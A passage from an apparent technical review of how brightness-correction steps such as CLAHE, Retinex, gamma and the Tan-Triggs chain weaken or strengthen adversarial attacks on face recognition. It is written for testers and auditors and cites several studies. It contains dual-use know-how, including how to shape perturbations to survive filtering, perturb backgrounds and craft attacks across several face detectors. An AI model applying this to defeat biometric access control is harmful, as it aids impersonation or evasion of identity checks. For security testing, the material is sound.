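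Pepper (2013) pointed out in the bug report *CLAHE is not consistent with variable image size* that OpenCV's tile setting controls the number of tiles, not their size, so the same settings behave differently on images of different sizes. He later concluded that this was not a bug, because CLAHE has no fixed specification. Scaling the clip limit by N keeps the gain cap roughly constant, but the amount of the face each tile covers still varies with image size. With an 8 × 8 grid, a tile in a 1920 × 1080 pixel frame measures 240 × 135 pixels, and a small face could fit inside one. CLAHE would then treat the face much as global equalization does, but with a cap on the gain.

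Other software uses the name for different procedures. NV5 Geospatial Software's *ADAPT HIST EQUAL* limits the slope directly, so a value of 3 means a slope of 3, and applies no limit by default. MeVis Medical Solutions' *CLAHE* clips the histogram but does not redistribute the removed pixels. If software without redistribution then stretched the result to the full output range, the cheek's gain would return to 26.

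The OpenCV code accepts only one channel at a time, so for a colour image a developer must also decide whether to correct red, green and blue separately or to correct a brightness channel and leave colour unchanged. The second option does not amplify a perturbation that changes only colour.

Kornia, a Python library for image processing with neural networks, follows OpenCV's clip-limit rule but gives each channel its own curves. Even in its "slow and differentiable" mode, the published code converts each pixel to a whole brightness level before looking up the output. The gradient therefore includes the pixel's effect on the histogram but omits the gain, which is how much the output changes as the pixel moves along the curve. A tester who relied on this gradient could underestimate an aware attack.

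### Local contrast normalization

Local contrast normalization compares each pixel with the average and spread of the pixels around it:

y = (x − m) / (s + c)

Here m is the mean brightness of the neighbourhood, s is its standard deviation, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula resembles scaling by the statistics of the whole picture, except that each neighbourhood gets its own multiplier.

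For a smooth cheek with s = 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale and c = 0.01, the gain for a change to one pixel is about

1 / (0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 33

This ignores the pixel's own small effect on m and s. In a neighbourhood of 7 × 7 pixels, that effect lowers the gain by about 3% for a typical pixel.

Changing any one of the other 48 pixels in that neighbourhood shifts the mean, which changes y by only about −0.7 times the change in that pixel. If an attacker raises all 49 pixels by the same amount, however, the mean rises by that amount too and y does not change. Local contrast normalization therefore removes any perturbation that is nearly constant across a neighbourhood.

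Independent noise does get through. If the attacker raises or lowers each pixel at random by 8/255, or 0.031, the variances of the skin texture and the noise add up:

s = √(0.02² + 0.031²) ≈ 0.037

The gain falls to 1/(0.037 + 0.01), or about 21. The strength of the skin texture falls from 0.67 in the clean output to 0.42, a loss of about a third. The noise comes out at 0.67, as strong as the texture was before the attack.

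A calculated attack can depend on the texture. Suppose each skin pixel is 0.02, or about 5 levels, above or below the local mean. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can then reverse the texture by lowering the brighter pixels and raising the darker ones.

| Change of 8 levels to every pixel | Local deviation | Strength of the skin texture in the output |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.020 | 0.67 |
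| Raise all pixels | 0.020 | 0.67 |
| Raise or lower at random | 0.037 | 0.42, plus noise of 0.67 |
| Exaggerate the texture | 0.051 | 0.84 |
| Reverse the texture | 0.011 | −0.53 |

Before normalization, the reversed texture is a little more than half as strong as the original. Afterwards it is about 80% as strong, because the formula divides by a smaller deviation.

The constant c limits the gain in completely flat areas to 1/c, which is 100 in this example. This matters if the crop has black padding, like the padding DeepFace adds, and the attacker can alter the finished crop. Raising a random half of the padding pixels by 8 levels produces a pattern with a strength of 0.61 in the output, nearly that of clean skin. A larger c would reduce this effect but also leave shadowed skin with less contrast.

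### Retinex

Retinex methods treat the brightness of each pixel as the product of two quantities: the light falling on that point, L, and the share of it that the surface reflects, R. The aim is to estimate L and remove it, so that mainly the face's own markings remain. In the single-scale version that Zheng and colleagues describe, a Gaussian blur F estimates the light, and the output is

r = log I − log(F ∗ I)

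where I is the picture and F ∗ I is the blurred picture. If the blur is wide, one pixel hardly changes it, and the gain is approximately 1/I. The same change therefore has a larger effect on a darker pixel.

In the gamma example, one cheek of the side-lit face is at 0.64 and the other is at 0.16. A freckle that reflects 10% less light than the skin around it is 16 levels darker than that skin on the bright cheek and 4 levels darker on the dim one. Retinex turns both differences into log 0.9, or −0.105 using natural logarithms, so the freckle looks the same on both cheeks, as intended.

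Raising one pixel by 8 levels changes the output by 0.048 on the bright cheek and 0.179 on the dim one. This perturbation is less than half as strong as the freckle on the bright cheek and nearly twice as strong as the freckle on the dim one. Those ratios were about the same before the correction, but the dim cheek may now affect the comparison more, as with gamma correction.

As with local contrast normalization, a perturbation that is constant over an area wider than the blur largely cancels out on even skin. The method works less well near a sharp shadow, because the blur mixes the lit and shadowed sides, making the estimate of the light at the edge about 0.40. The output is 0.47 just inside the lit side and −0.92 just inside the shadow, although it is close to zero on even skin farther away. Zheng and colleagues call these bright and dark bands halos. Here the lamp causes them, and they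 are about four to nine times as strong as the freckle.

### The Tan and Triggs chain

Xiaoyang Tan and Bill Triggs designed a three-step correction for face recognition in difficult lighting. It applies gamma correction, then filters the image to keep detail within a certain range of sizes, and finally evens out the overall contrast. They recommend γ = 0.2, filter widths of 1 and 2 pixels, an exponent α of 0.1 and a threshold τ of 10.

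Gamma correction with γ = 0.2 multiplies a small perturbation by 0.87 on the dim cheek and by 0.29 on the bright one, so the same perturbation ends up three times as strong on the dim cheek as on the bright one.

The filter is a difference of Gaussians. It blurs the picture twice, with widths of 1 and 2 pixels, and subtracts the more blurred version from the less blurred one. Both blurs keep broad shading, so subtraction removes it, and neither blur keeps the finest detail. For a wave-like pattern that repeats every p pixels in one direction, the share of its amplitude that passes is

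D = e^(−ω²/2) − e^(−2ω²), with ω = 2π/p

Setting the derivative to zero gives ω² = ln 4 / 1.5, so ω is about 0.96 and the filter most strongly passes patterns that repeat about every 6.5 pixels. The following shares are for filters with weights sampled at whole pixels, as in ordinary software.

| Length of one light-and-dark cycle | Share of the amplitude that passes |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 1.4% |
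| 3 pixels | 11% |
| 4 pixels | 28% |
| 6.5 pixels | 47% |
| 10 pixels | 37% |
| 20 pixels | 13% |
| 40 pixels | 4% |
| Uniform change | 0% |

The filter almost completely removes a perturbation that alternates from one pixel to the next, reducing eight levels to about 0.1. If the signs are random and independent at each pixel, about 19% of the strength remains, because random noise contains patterns of every length. An attacker who knows about the filter would do better to concentrate on patterns about 6.5 pixels long, or roughly one seventeenth of the width of a 112-pixel crop. The filter can't block those without also losing the facial detail it is meant to keep.

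The final step, contrast equalization, makes up for the strength that the filter removed. It divides every pixel by a measure of the typical contrast in the whole picture:

I ← I / (mean |I|^α)^(1/α)

It then repeats the division, capping values at τ when it calculates the mean, and finally replaces I with τ · tanh(I/τ). This last step leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones. It multiplies a small change by 0.99 where the value is 1, by 0.42 where it is 10 and by 0.07 where it is 20, so it weakens any change made on top of a strong edge or halo.

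The small exponent keeps a few very strong edges from dominating the mean, but it makes the mean sensitive to changes in smooth areas. For example, suppose half the pixels in a filtered picture, around the eyes and mouth, have a strength of 1, and the other half, on the smooth skin of the cheeks and forehead, have a strength of 0.01. Contrast equalization brings the strong half to about 6.5. If an attack raises the smooth half to 0.1 and leaves the strong half unchanged, the strong half reaches only 2.9. A faint perturbation on the skin can therefore weaken the eyes and mouth by more than half.

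Zheng and colleagues found that the chain can produce halos under side lighting, because the edge of a shadow can be as steep as the edge of a facial feature. Their alternative applies contrast equalization to separate blocks of the picture, so smooth skin in one block no longer affects the divisor in another. It then stretches the result so its darkest value becomes 0 and its brightest 255. This stretch depends on the whole picture, so an attacker who changes the darkest or brightest pixel can alter the scale everywhere.

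An adaptive version of the chain sets its parameters from each picture. Sharma, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *A Lightweight Transformer with Phase-Only Cross-Attention for Illumination-Invariant Biometric Authentication*, designed it for near-infrared pictures of the forehead and the area around the eyes, not for ordinary face pictures. They calculate the exponent as

γ = max(0.2, min(1, 1 − σ))

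where σ is the standard deviation of the picture's brightness. On the 0-to-1 scale, σ cannot exceed 0.5, so γ stays between 0.5 and 1 and never reaches the value of 0.2 in the original chain. An attacker can hardly influence it. If σ is 0.2, independent noise of ±8 levels lowers γ only from 0.800 to 0.798.

The other settings are harder to interpret because they depend on a brightness scale that the formulas do not specify, so anyone auditing this version also needs the code. The width of the narrower blur equals the standard deviation of the gamma-corrected picture, and the wider blur is twice as wide. A deviation of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale would give widths of 0.2 and 0.4 pixels, which pass mainly the finest detail. The same deviation on the 0-to-255 scale would give 51 and 102 pixels, which pass much broader shading.

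### Exposure fusion

Exposure fusion combines several darker and brighter versions of a scene, taking each area mostly from the version that shows it best. The versions can be separate photographs or copies of one photograph with different tone curves applied. The software weights every pixel in each version, usually by local contrast, colour saturation and closeness to medium brightness. It then blends the versions at several levels of detail to avoid visible seams.

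A simplified case with two versions shows how the weights affect the gain. Let one version be the original, x, and the other a brightened copy, √x:

output = w₁x + w₂√x, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Suppose the weights depend only on closeness to medium brightness, following a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a width of 0.2. In an even area of brightness 0.16, the brightened copy gets a weight of 0.79 and the original gets 0.21. If the software smooths the weights over a wide area, changing one pixel leaves them almost unchanged, and the gain is

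0.21 × 1 + 0.79 × 1.25 ≈ 1.20

Raising the whole area by a small amount also changes the weights. The original moves a little closer to medium brightness and gets more weight, which lowers the output and reduces the gain from 1.20 to 0.98. Attackers who can push the weights in the other direction would get a gain above 1.20, so a calculation that treats the weights as fixed can overestimate or underestimate the gain.

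### Learned low-light enhancers

Many learned enhancers use the Retinex idea but let a neural network estimate the light. An, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Striving for Faster and Better*, describe the common form as

output = y / u

where y is the dark picture and u is the network's estimate of the light at each pixel. The attacker can change the output by changing y, or by changing the network's estimate u.

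Suppose a pixel has y = 0.10 and u = 0.20, so the output y/u is 0.50. If u stays fixed, the gain is 1/u, or 5. If the attacker brightens the whole area and u rises by the same amount as y, the gain is only 2.5. But a perturbation that makes the network lower u from 0.20 to 0.19 raises the output by 0.026, or about 7 levels, even if y at that pixel doesn't change. If u varies slowly across the picture, the error affects a whole area of the face.

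The size of the area that can influence a pixel depends on the network. An and colleagues built an enhancer with a single layer that processes blocks of 3 × 3 pixels and has 81 weights to learn. The estimate of the light at each pixel depends only on that pixel and its nearest neighbours, and a tester can easily differentiate through the enhancer. Other enhancers they review apply brightness curves chosen for each picture, or use transformers or diffusion models, which can draw on much larger areas.

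If an enhancer uses the whole frame, an attacker may not need to alter the face. A perturbation in the background can change how the network brightens the face, and that change remains after the software crops out the background. A test that perturbs only the final crop would miss this attack.

Some enhancers also remove noise, which might weaken a perturbation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement*, argue that many current enhancers restore brightness well but suppress noise poorly. Brightening first can amplify the noise, and removing noise first can smooth away faint detail. Their method estimates the noise in a picture and adjusts the enhancement to match.

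The "attack" in that paper's title is simulated sensor noise, added to training pictures after converting them back to approximate raw sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues state that it is not an attack calculated from gradients, and they did not set out to test face recognition. Their observation about noise makes it plausible that an enhancer will also amplify an adversarial perturbation, but noise and perturbations can behave differently. A network that has learned to recognize the random pattern of sensor noise may leave a calculated pattern in place, or treat it as facial detail and strengthen it.

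## When a correction weakens an attack

A correction step can weaken an attack designed without knowledge of it in three ways. The attack's pattern may no longer match how the network responds to the corrected image, the correction may filter out the patterns the attack relies on, or rounding and clipping may erase small changes. Published success rates usually mix these effects, but an auditor needs to separate them because a result for one kind of preprocessing may not apply to another.

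Kilany and Mahfouz divide defences for face verification into preprocessing and robust optimization, which trains the network to resist attacks. Brightness correction counts as preprocessing, although engineers add it to improve recognition. Most of the evidence on faces concerns other kinds of preprocessing, such as cropping, compression and blurring.

### The pattern no longer fits the network's response

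Adversarial noise, unlike ordinary noise, is specific to one picture and one recognition model, according to Tan's *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*. If a correction changes the picture, the noise in some pixels may move the network's score in the opposite direction. In the three-pixel example, an attack meant to raise the score lowered it.

A simple case shows how quickly this can weaken an attack. Suppose N pixels matter equally, the network responds to each with a weight of w, and the attacker changes each by ε. If a share q of those changes still pushes the score the right way after correction, the total effect is

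wεqN − wε(1 − q)N = (2q − 1)wεN

The attack keeps half its strength if 75% of its changes still point in the intended direction after the correction, and none if only 50% do. The correction's gain multiplies the remaining strength. A correction with a gain of 2 that leaves 75% of the changes pointing in the intended direction would therefore have no net effect on the attack's strength, even though it alters the perturbation a great deal.

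### A different face detector

Changing the crop can cause a misfit without any change in brightness. Croft and colleagues tested this on 3,000 pictures of 300 people from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity portraits. They ran three dodging attacks:

- MIM repeats gradient steps with momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones.
- LowKey also attacks a blurred copy of the picture and penalizes visible changes.
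- TIP-IM moves the embedding towards other people's faces, and rotates and shifts the picture during the search.

Each attack ran with seven face detectors and four resizing methods. The attacker and the target system used the same ArcFace network, so the only things the attacker didn't know were the target's detector or resizing method, when these differed from the attacker's own.

When the detectors matched, all three attacks succeeded on 99% to 100% of pictures. The table gives some results for LowKey. Similarity here is the average score between a clean picture and its attacked copy, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

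| Detector used in the attack | Detector used by the system | Similarity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | −0.58 | 100% |
| MTCNN | RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99% |
| MTCNN | Dlib | 0.56 | 96% |
| MTCNN | OpenCV | 0.39 | 66% |
| OpenCV | MTCNN | 0.35 | 94% |
| MediaPipe | OpenCV | 0.67 | 22% |
| CenterFace | OpenCV | 0.71 | 22% |

The effect depends on which detector the attacker uses. Attacks made with MTCNN lost a third of their success against OpenCV, but attacks made with OpenCV lost only 6 percentage points against MTCNN. Heat maps of the network's response show that the regions that mattered most for recognition changed with the crop, which may explain the effect. However, the overlap between crops was a poor predictor of how much an attack weakened. For attacks made with CenterFace, it explained only about 15% of the variation.

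A large change in similarity can also leave the success rate almost unchanged. Against Dlib, the average similarity rose from −0.58 to 0.56, but the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. Against OpenCV, the similarity was lower, at 0.39, but the attack succeeded only 66% of the time. Each system had its own threshold, so a tester can't compare scores from two systems without knowing both thresholds.

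Croft and colleagues set those thresholds at a false acceptance rate of 5%, which is lenient. A stricter threshold makes dodging easier, so a mismatched detector would probably protect a high-security system less than these figures suggest. The size of the perturbations is also uncertain. The paper lists budgets of 8 levels for MIM and LowKey and 12 for TIP-IM, but it reports a picture fidelity of about 12.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 60 levels.

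An attack can weaken itself by changing where the detector crops the face. Most of the experiments reused the face region found in the clean picture. When MTCNN searched the attacked picture, the new region overlapped the old one by about 93%, and the similarity for LowKey rose from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the attacker had used the same detector. That rise is about a quarter of the gap between −0.58 and 0.56, the similarity the attack reached against Dlib. A brightness correction applied before detection could weaken an attack in the same way if it moves the crop.

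Attackers can recover much of the loss by calculating a perturbation for several detectors and resizing methods at once. This raised LowKey's success against OpenCV from 66% to 90%. None of the systems in the study corrected brightness.

### Filtering out fine patterns

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it weakens patterns that alternate quickly between light and dark. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the strength of a pattern that repeats every p pixels by

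e^(−2π²σ²/p²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves about 1% of the amplitude of a pattern that repeats every two pixels, 29% for one that repeats every four and 73% for one that repeats every eight. Facial features are mostly broader than these patterns, so a mild blur can remove much of a fine perturbation with little loss of recognition accuracy.

Among brightness corrections, the Tan and Triggs chain includes a blurring filter, which removes fine patterns. Retinex and local contrast normalization remove broad patterns instead. Gamma correction is a tone curve and does neither, so we can infer little about its effect from experiments with blurring.

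Shrinking an image also filters out fine patterns, but the resizing method hardly mattered in the CelebA-HQ experiments. For LowKey, the similarity stayed between −0.59 and −0.45 in all 16 combinations of the attacker's and the system's resizing methods. The attacks already included a resizing step, so they probably relied on patterns broad enough to survive any of the four methods.

MIM made with nearest-neighbour resizing was an exception. Its similarity stayed between 0.87 and 0.99, so the attack had almost no effect. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and skips the rest, so an attack made with it may leave most of the original picture unchanged. An averaging method would then dilute the few changed pixels. That doesn't explain why the attack also failed against a system that used nearest-neighbour resizing.

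Earlier work on traffic signs gives an idea of how much smoothing is too much. In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) placed averaging filters in front of a network trained on German road signs. They used three attacks that did not account for the filters: FGSM, a repeated version of it, and L-BFGS, which searches for a very small perturbation that changes the network's answer. The filters prevented the five errors the attacks aimed for, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 60 km/h.

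Accuracy improved as the filters averaged more pixels, up to about 32, and then fell because larger filters removed little more of the perturbation but continued to blur the sign. If the changes at n pixels are independent, their average is smaller by a factor of √n, so about 18% remains with 32 pixels and 12.5% with 64. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) reported a similar result. Against attacks that didn't account for the filter, filtering raised the share of pictures with the right answer among the network's top five from 10% to as much as 89%, and stronger smoothing then lowered it. The 2018 paper also tested an attack that took the filter into account, and that attack succeeded despite the filtering.

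### Rounding small changes away

Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to a few levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, 17 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Suppose an attack raises every pixel by 1.3 steps, about the largest change allowed in Mahmoudifar's thesis. If the pixels' brightness values are evenly spread, only about 8% of them cross a rounding boundary, and the rest round to the same value as without the attack.

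Rounding concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels without reducing its average size. Each pixel that crosses a boundary jumps by 17 levels, so the average change over all pixels is still 1.3 levels. If the changed pixels are typical of the rest, the total push on the score stays about the same. The attack can still weaken because the network now receives a coarser image and may respond to it differently.

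Clipping and 8-bit rounding can erase an adversarial change completely, as described for tone curves. But they do little against attacks with the usual budget of 8 levels unless the correction is severe enough to also damage the face image.

### Compression, blurring and bit depth in face verification

Mahmoudifar tested four kinds of preprocessing against FGSM and PGD on the 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs described earlier. The four were JPEG compression at quality 50, Gaussian blur with a radius of 1, a 3 × 3 median filter, and reduction to 4 bits. The system kept its original threshold, and all the attacks were computed without accounting for the preprocessing.

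The table gives the results at the largest budget, 0.010 on the scale of −1 to 1. Without preprocessing, clean accuracy is 100% because the test included only pairs that the system had judged correctly.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | FGSM success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55.75% | 66.00% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.50% | 33.00% | 40.25% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.00% | 34.50% | 43.50% |
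| Median filter | 99.75% | 40.50% | 49.00% |
| 4-bit depth | 99.00% | 40.75% | 47.25% |

JPEG compression, which combines filtering with rounding, worked best. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, separates each block into coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually in larger steps for the fine ones.

JPEG compression gave a modest benefit, about the same as cutting the attacker's perturbation budget by 40%. PGD succeeded on 40.25% of pairs against JPEG at a budget of 0.010, and on 41.5% without preprocessing at 0.006. A budget of 0.010 is only about 1.3 brightness levels, so an attacker allowed the usual 8 levels could use a much larger perturbation to offset the compression, although the thesis did not test budgets that large.

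Rounding to 8 bits may account for some of the improvement. JPEG compression works on images with whole-number brightness levels, so preparing an attacked crop for it would probably round a change of 1.3 levels down to 1. That would be like lowering the budget from 0.010 to about 0.008. Without preprocessing, FGSM's success rate was 55.75% at the higher budget and 47% at the lower one. Testing attacked crops that were only rounded to 8 bits would show how much of the benefit came from compression rather than rounding.

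Much of PGD's useful perturbation was probably in patterns broad enough to survive blurring. A blur with σ = 1 reduces independent random noise to about 28% of its strength. If PGD's perturbation had behaved like such noise, the blur would have reduced its budget to about 0.003. PGD succeeded on 9.5% of pairs at a budget of 0.002 and 24.5% at 0.004, both well below the 43.5% measured after blurring.

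### Genuine and impostor pairs

Impostor pairs were easier to attack than genuine pairs at every budget Mahmoudifar tried. At a budget of 0.006, for example, PGD flipped 55.5% of the impostor pairs and 27.5% of the genuine pairs. This is probably because impostor pairs were closer to the threshold on average. The average impostor pair was 0.24 below it, while the average genuine pair, with a similarity of 0.607, was 0.38 above it.

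The thesis gives separate error rates for clean pictures after preprocessing:

| Preprocessing | Genuine pairs wrongly rejected | Impostor pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Gaussian blur | 1 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Median filter | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| 4-bit depth | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

For attacked pictures, the paper gives only the combined success rate after preprocessing, not the rate for impostor pairs, which matters most for access control. With JPEG compression, PGD succeeded on 161 of the 400 pairs, compared with 264 without it. In the worst case, all 161 could be impostor pairs, almost as many as the 165 that PGD flipped without preprocessing. That split is unlikely, but the combined rate can't rule it out. Anyone who tests a correction step should report results for impostor and same-person pairs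 separately.

### Networks trained on preprocessed pictures

A network can lose accuracy on preprocessed pictures simply because it learned on ordinary ones. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, examined this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs of objects and animals. They compared five methods:

- averaging the network's answers over 30 random crops
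- reducing the picture to 3 bits
- JPEG compression at quality 75
- total variation minimization, which keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds a smooth picture from them
- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs

The network was 76% accurate on clean pictures, but without preprocessing the attacks fooled it nearly every time. The attackers knew the network but not the preprocessing, which the paper calls a "gray-box" setting. Random crops raised accuracy under attack to 40–60%, and total variation minimization and quilting raised it to 30–40%.

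Guo and colleagues then trained new networks on preprocessed pictures and reused the attacks made for the old network. Every method now worked much better, and quilting stopped 80% to 90% of the attacks. But part of this gain came from using attacks made for a different network. When the attacks targeted the new networks but still didn't account for the preprocessing, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction gave little protection. The other three methods kept accuracy at up to about 50%.

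The same mistake is easy to make with face recognition. Suppose a supplier trains a recognition network on gamma-corrected images, and a tester attacks it with perturbations made for a public network. Most of those attacks may fail because the networks differ, and the tester could wrongly credit the gamma correction. The tester should compute the perturbations using the supplier's network.

Guo and colleagues also argued that preprocessing protects best when it is random and hard to differentiate through. Gamma correction and the logarithmic curve are neither, so this argument gives little reason to expect lasting protection from them.

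### Sending a picture back through a camera pipeline

*All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) describes a defence that does include brightness processing. It uses a trained network to convert an attacked picture into an estimate of the raw sensor readings behind it. Two camera pipelines then each turn this estimate back into a viewable picture. One pipeline is a neural network, and the other is conventional software that includes a contrast adjustment. The final picture is a weighted average, with 70% from the neural pipeline and 30% from the conventional one.

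Against PGD attacks that didn't account for preprocessing, with a perturbation budget of 4 levels, the camera defence kept ImageNet accuracy at 66%, compared with 44% for total variation minimization and 22% for JPEG compression. Under an attack designed to get around preprocessing, accuracy fell to 39% with the camera defence, 6% with total variation minimization and less than 0.1% with JPEG compression.

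The contrast and gamma stages do not seem to be the source of the protection. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions that converted the picture back only to a later stage of the camera pipeline. Accuracy under PGD was 60% for the stage just after colour reconstruction and 51% for the gamma stage. Training on artificial raw data instead of real sensor readings also lowered accuracy, from 66% to 47%. The defence appears to work mainly because its networks have learned what real sensor data looks like, information that an ordinary camera's tone curve does not contain.

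### No direct test of gamma, CLAHE or Retinex on faces

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to test how correcting images with gamma correction, CLAHE or Retinex before they reach a face recognition network affects adversarial attacks. The gains in the previous sections can be calculated, but nobody seems to have measured how often they change a match decision.

The closest result is from *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems* (2021), which found that both linear and non-linear brightness changes reduced the success of sticker attacks, which alter a visible patch of the face. This is evidence that, in face recognition, a brightness change can weaken an attack made without accounting for it. But a sticker can change pixels by far more than 8 levels, so the result may not apply to a faint perturbation over the whole face. Linear changes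 also weakened the attacks, which suggests that non-linear gain is not the only cause.

Face systems also use these corrections for other purposes. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) applies CLAHE and then gamma correction before checking for presentation attacks, such as a printed photograph held up to the camera. It sets the CLAHE clip limit to 2.5 for African subjects and 2.0 for Central Asian and East Asian subjects, and sets γ to 1.3 for African subjects and 1.05 for everyone else.

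The effect of gamma correction on an attack depends on the formula as well as the value of γ. With the formula x^γ, setting γ = 1.3 darkens the picture and has a gain of 0.75 at a brightness of 0.16. Some software uses x^(1/γ) instead, which brightens the picture and has a gain of 1.17 at the same brightness. The same written setting could shrink a perturbation on dark skin or enlarge it, and the effect would differ between ethnic groups.

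## When a correction strengthens an attack

A correction can also help an attacker who did not plan for it. It can amplify the perturbation where the network is sensitive, amplify noise in smooth or dark skin, or remove detail that distinguishes one face from another. A learned enhancer can also add its own errors. There appear to be no direct tests of gamma correction, CLAHE or Retinex on attacked faces, so the evidence comes from calculation, other kinds of preprocessing and general image classification.

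### High gain where the network is sensitive

A high gain at a pixel helps the attacker most if the network responds strongly to that pixel and the attacker's change still moves the score in the intended direction. In the earlier three-pixel example, correction with γ = 0.5 raised the attack's effect from 12 levels to 18.5 when the network relied mainly on the dark pixel.

A correction is less likely to strengthen an attack that fits the corrected picture poorly. If 75% of equally important changes still push the score the right way, a gain of 2 only cancels the loss, as calculated earlier. If only 60% do, the gain has to exceed 5 before the attack becomes stronger. Mild gamma correction is therefore unlikely to strengthen such an attack, but equalization without a clip limit could.

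A tester can check whether gain is the cause by comparing g(x + δ), the attacked picture after correction, with g(x) + δ, the corrected clean picture with the original perturbation added. Both contain the same corrected face, but only g(x + δ) contains the amplified perturbation. If the system makes the error on g(x + δ) but not on g(x) + δ, the amplification caused it.

A correction with high gain doesn't necessarily help the attacker. Sharpening enlarges differences between neighbouring pixels, so it should enlarge a fine perturbation too. Yet *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) cites earlier studies that used sharpening to defend pictures that had already been attacked, and explores sharpening pictures before an attack. That work did not concern face recognition.

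### Noise in smooth or dark skin

FGSM changes pixels by the full amount allowed, even on a smooth cheek that hardly affects the score. The resulting pattern is faint, but a local correction can make it strong. In the earlier cheek example, adaptive equalization multiplied the perturbation by 8 without a clip limit and by 2.6 with a clip limit of 3.

CLAHE's clip limit greatly reduces noise amplification but does not prevent it, as descriptions of the method sometimes claim. A paper on brain scans, *an interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026), states that CLAHE with a limit of 2.0 prevents noise amplification in uniform regions. By the standard formula, a change to one pixel in the example cheek would still be amplified about 2.9 times.

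Amplified noise is more useful for dodging than for impersonation, because random changes can spoil a match between two pictures of one person but are unlikely to move the embedding towards a particular stranger. Suppose 2,000 cheek pixels matter equally, with a response of w each, and the attacker changes each by ε. If all the changes push the score the same way, their combined effect is 2,000wε. If the correction has made their directions random, the typical effect is only √2,000wε, or about 45wε. A gain of 2.6 raises that to about 116wε, which is still far below 2,000wε.

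A tester can check for this effect by keeping the perturbation only on smooth skin. If the correction raises the success rate of this partial attack, the perturbation on skin is contributing to the effect. The tester can then randomly reverse the sign of each pixel's change to distinguish noise from a calculated pattern. If the scrambled perturbation works about as well, the correction is mainly amplifying noise.

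Skin brightness also matters. After correction with γ = 0.5, the same perturbation is twice as strong on skin with a brightness of 0.16 as on skin at 0.64. The correction amplifies facial detail too, so this doesn't establish that people with darker skin are easier to attack. But an average over all faces could hide a difference, so testers should compare success rates at different skin brightnesses.

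### Lost detail and a smaller margin

A correction can help an attacker without enlarging the perturbation, by removing facial detail and so lowering the similarity score of a genuine pair. Suppose the pair scores 0.40, the acceptance threshold is 0.227 and an attack lowers the score by 0.10. The system still accepts the pair at 0.30. If a correction first lowers the clean score to 0.30, the same attack takes it to 0.20 and the system rejects the pair.

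Impersonation becomes easier if a correction makes different people look more alike. If it raises an impostor pair's similarity score from 0.12 to 0.17, an attack that adds 0.07 brings the score to 0.24 instead of 0.19. A system with an acceptance threshold between those two values would then accept the impostor.

*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) tested pose correction and image restoration with two recognition networks, ArcFace and FaceNet. It found that applying these tools indiscriminately to every image can lower recognition performance, even when the results look good. The choice of enhancer can also matter a great deal. *PASDiff*, a method for low-light faces, reached a recognition accuracy more than 8% higher than the next best method, according to its 2026 paper.

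Two other papers report more favourable results. *Restore What Matters* (2026) found modest gains from restoring low-quality faces, and recommends preserving the features that identify a person over making the picture look good. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that accuracy on damaged pictures rose from 29.1% to 84.5%. The percentages in its breakdown by type of damage are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests a small test. None of these four papers tested adversarial attacks, so their results apply only to clean scores, which are the starting point for an attack.

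The threshold can also go out of date when preprocessing changes. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) studied dodging attacks that people apply to their own photographs to avoid recognition. They checked thresholds that other researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021. For the network MobileFace, the copied threshold gave a false acceptance rate of 0.79% on aligned faces and 5.36% on whole photographs. The difference came from alignment and framing, but a brightness correction could shift impostor scores in a similar way.

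If lost detail is the cause, the correction will move the clean scores towards the threshold, while the attack will change the score by no more than before. The tester should then set a new threshold that restores the original false acceptance rate. If the extra impersonations disappear, the old threshold caused them. A stricter threshold cannot recover the detail lost in genuine pairs.

### Alignment sometimes helped attacks on faces

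Parlayıcı and colleagues also found a case in which a preprocessing step strengthened attacks that were computed without accounting for it. They computed perturbations for whole photographs, then ran the same files through a system that aligns and crops faces. Aligning and cropping weakened the attacks overall. On 1,000 photographs, the success rate of MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that Croft and colleagues call MIM, fell from 54.8% to 24.4%.

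To find the cause, they added the system's stages one at a time on 300 photographs. Resampling the face at a different scale and position accounted for most of the loss. But the perturbations also moved the detected landmarks by 2.56 pixels on average, and the resulting misalignment raised the success rates of three attacks by 1.8 to 4.4 percentage points.

In contrast, Croft and colleagues found that a shifted detection weakened the attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues attribute the difference to where each attacker calculated the perturbation. Croft's attacks were fitted to one particular crop, so moving the crop made them less effective. A small shift weakens a perturbation made for the whole photograph less, and the badly aligned face also makes recognition less accurate.

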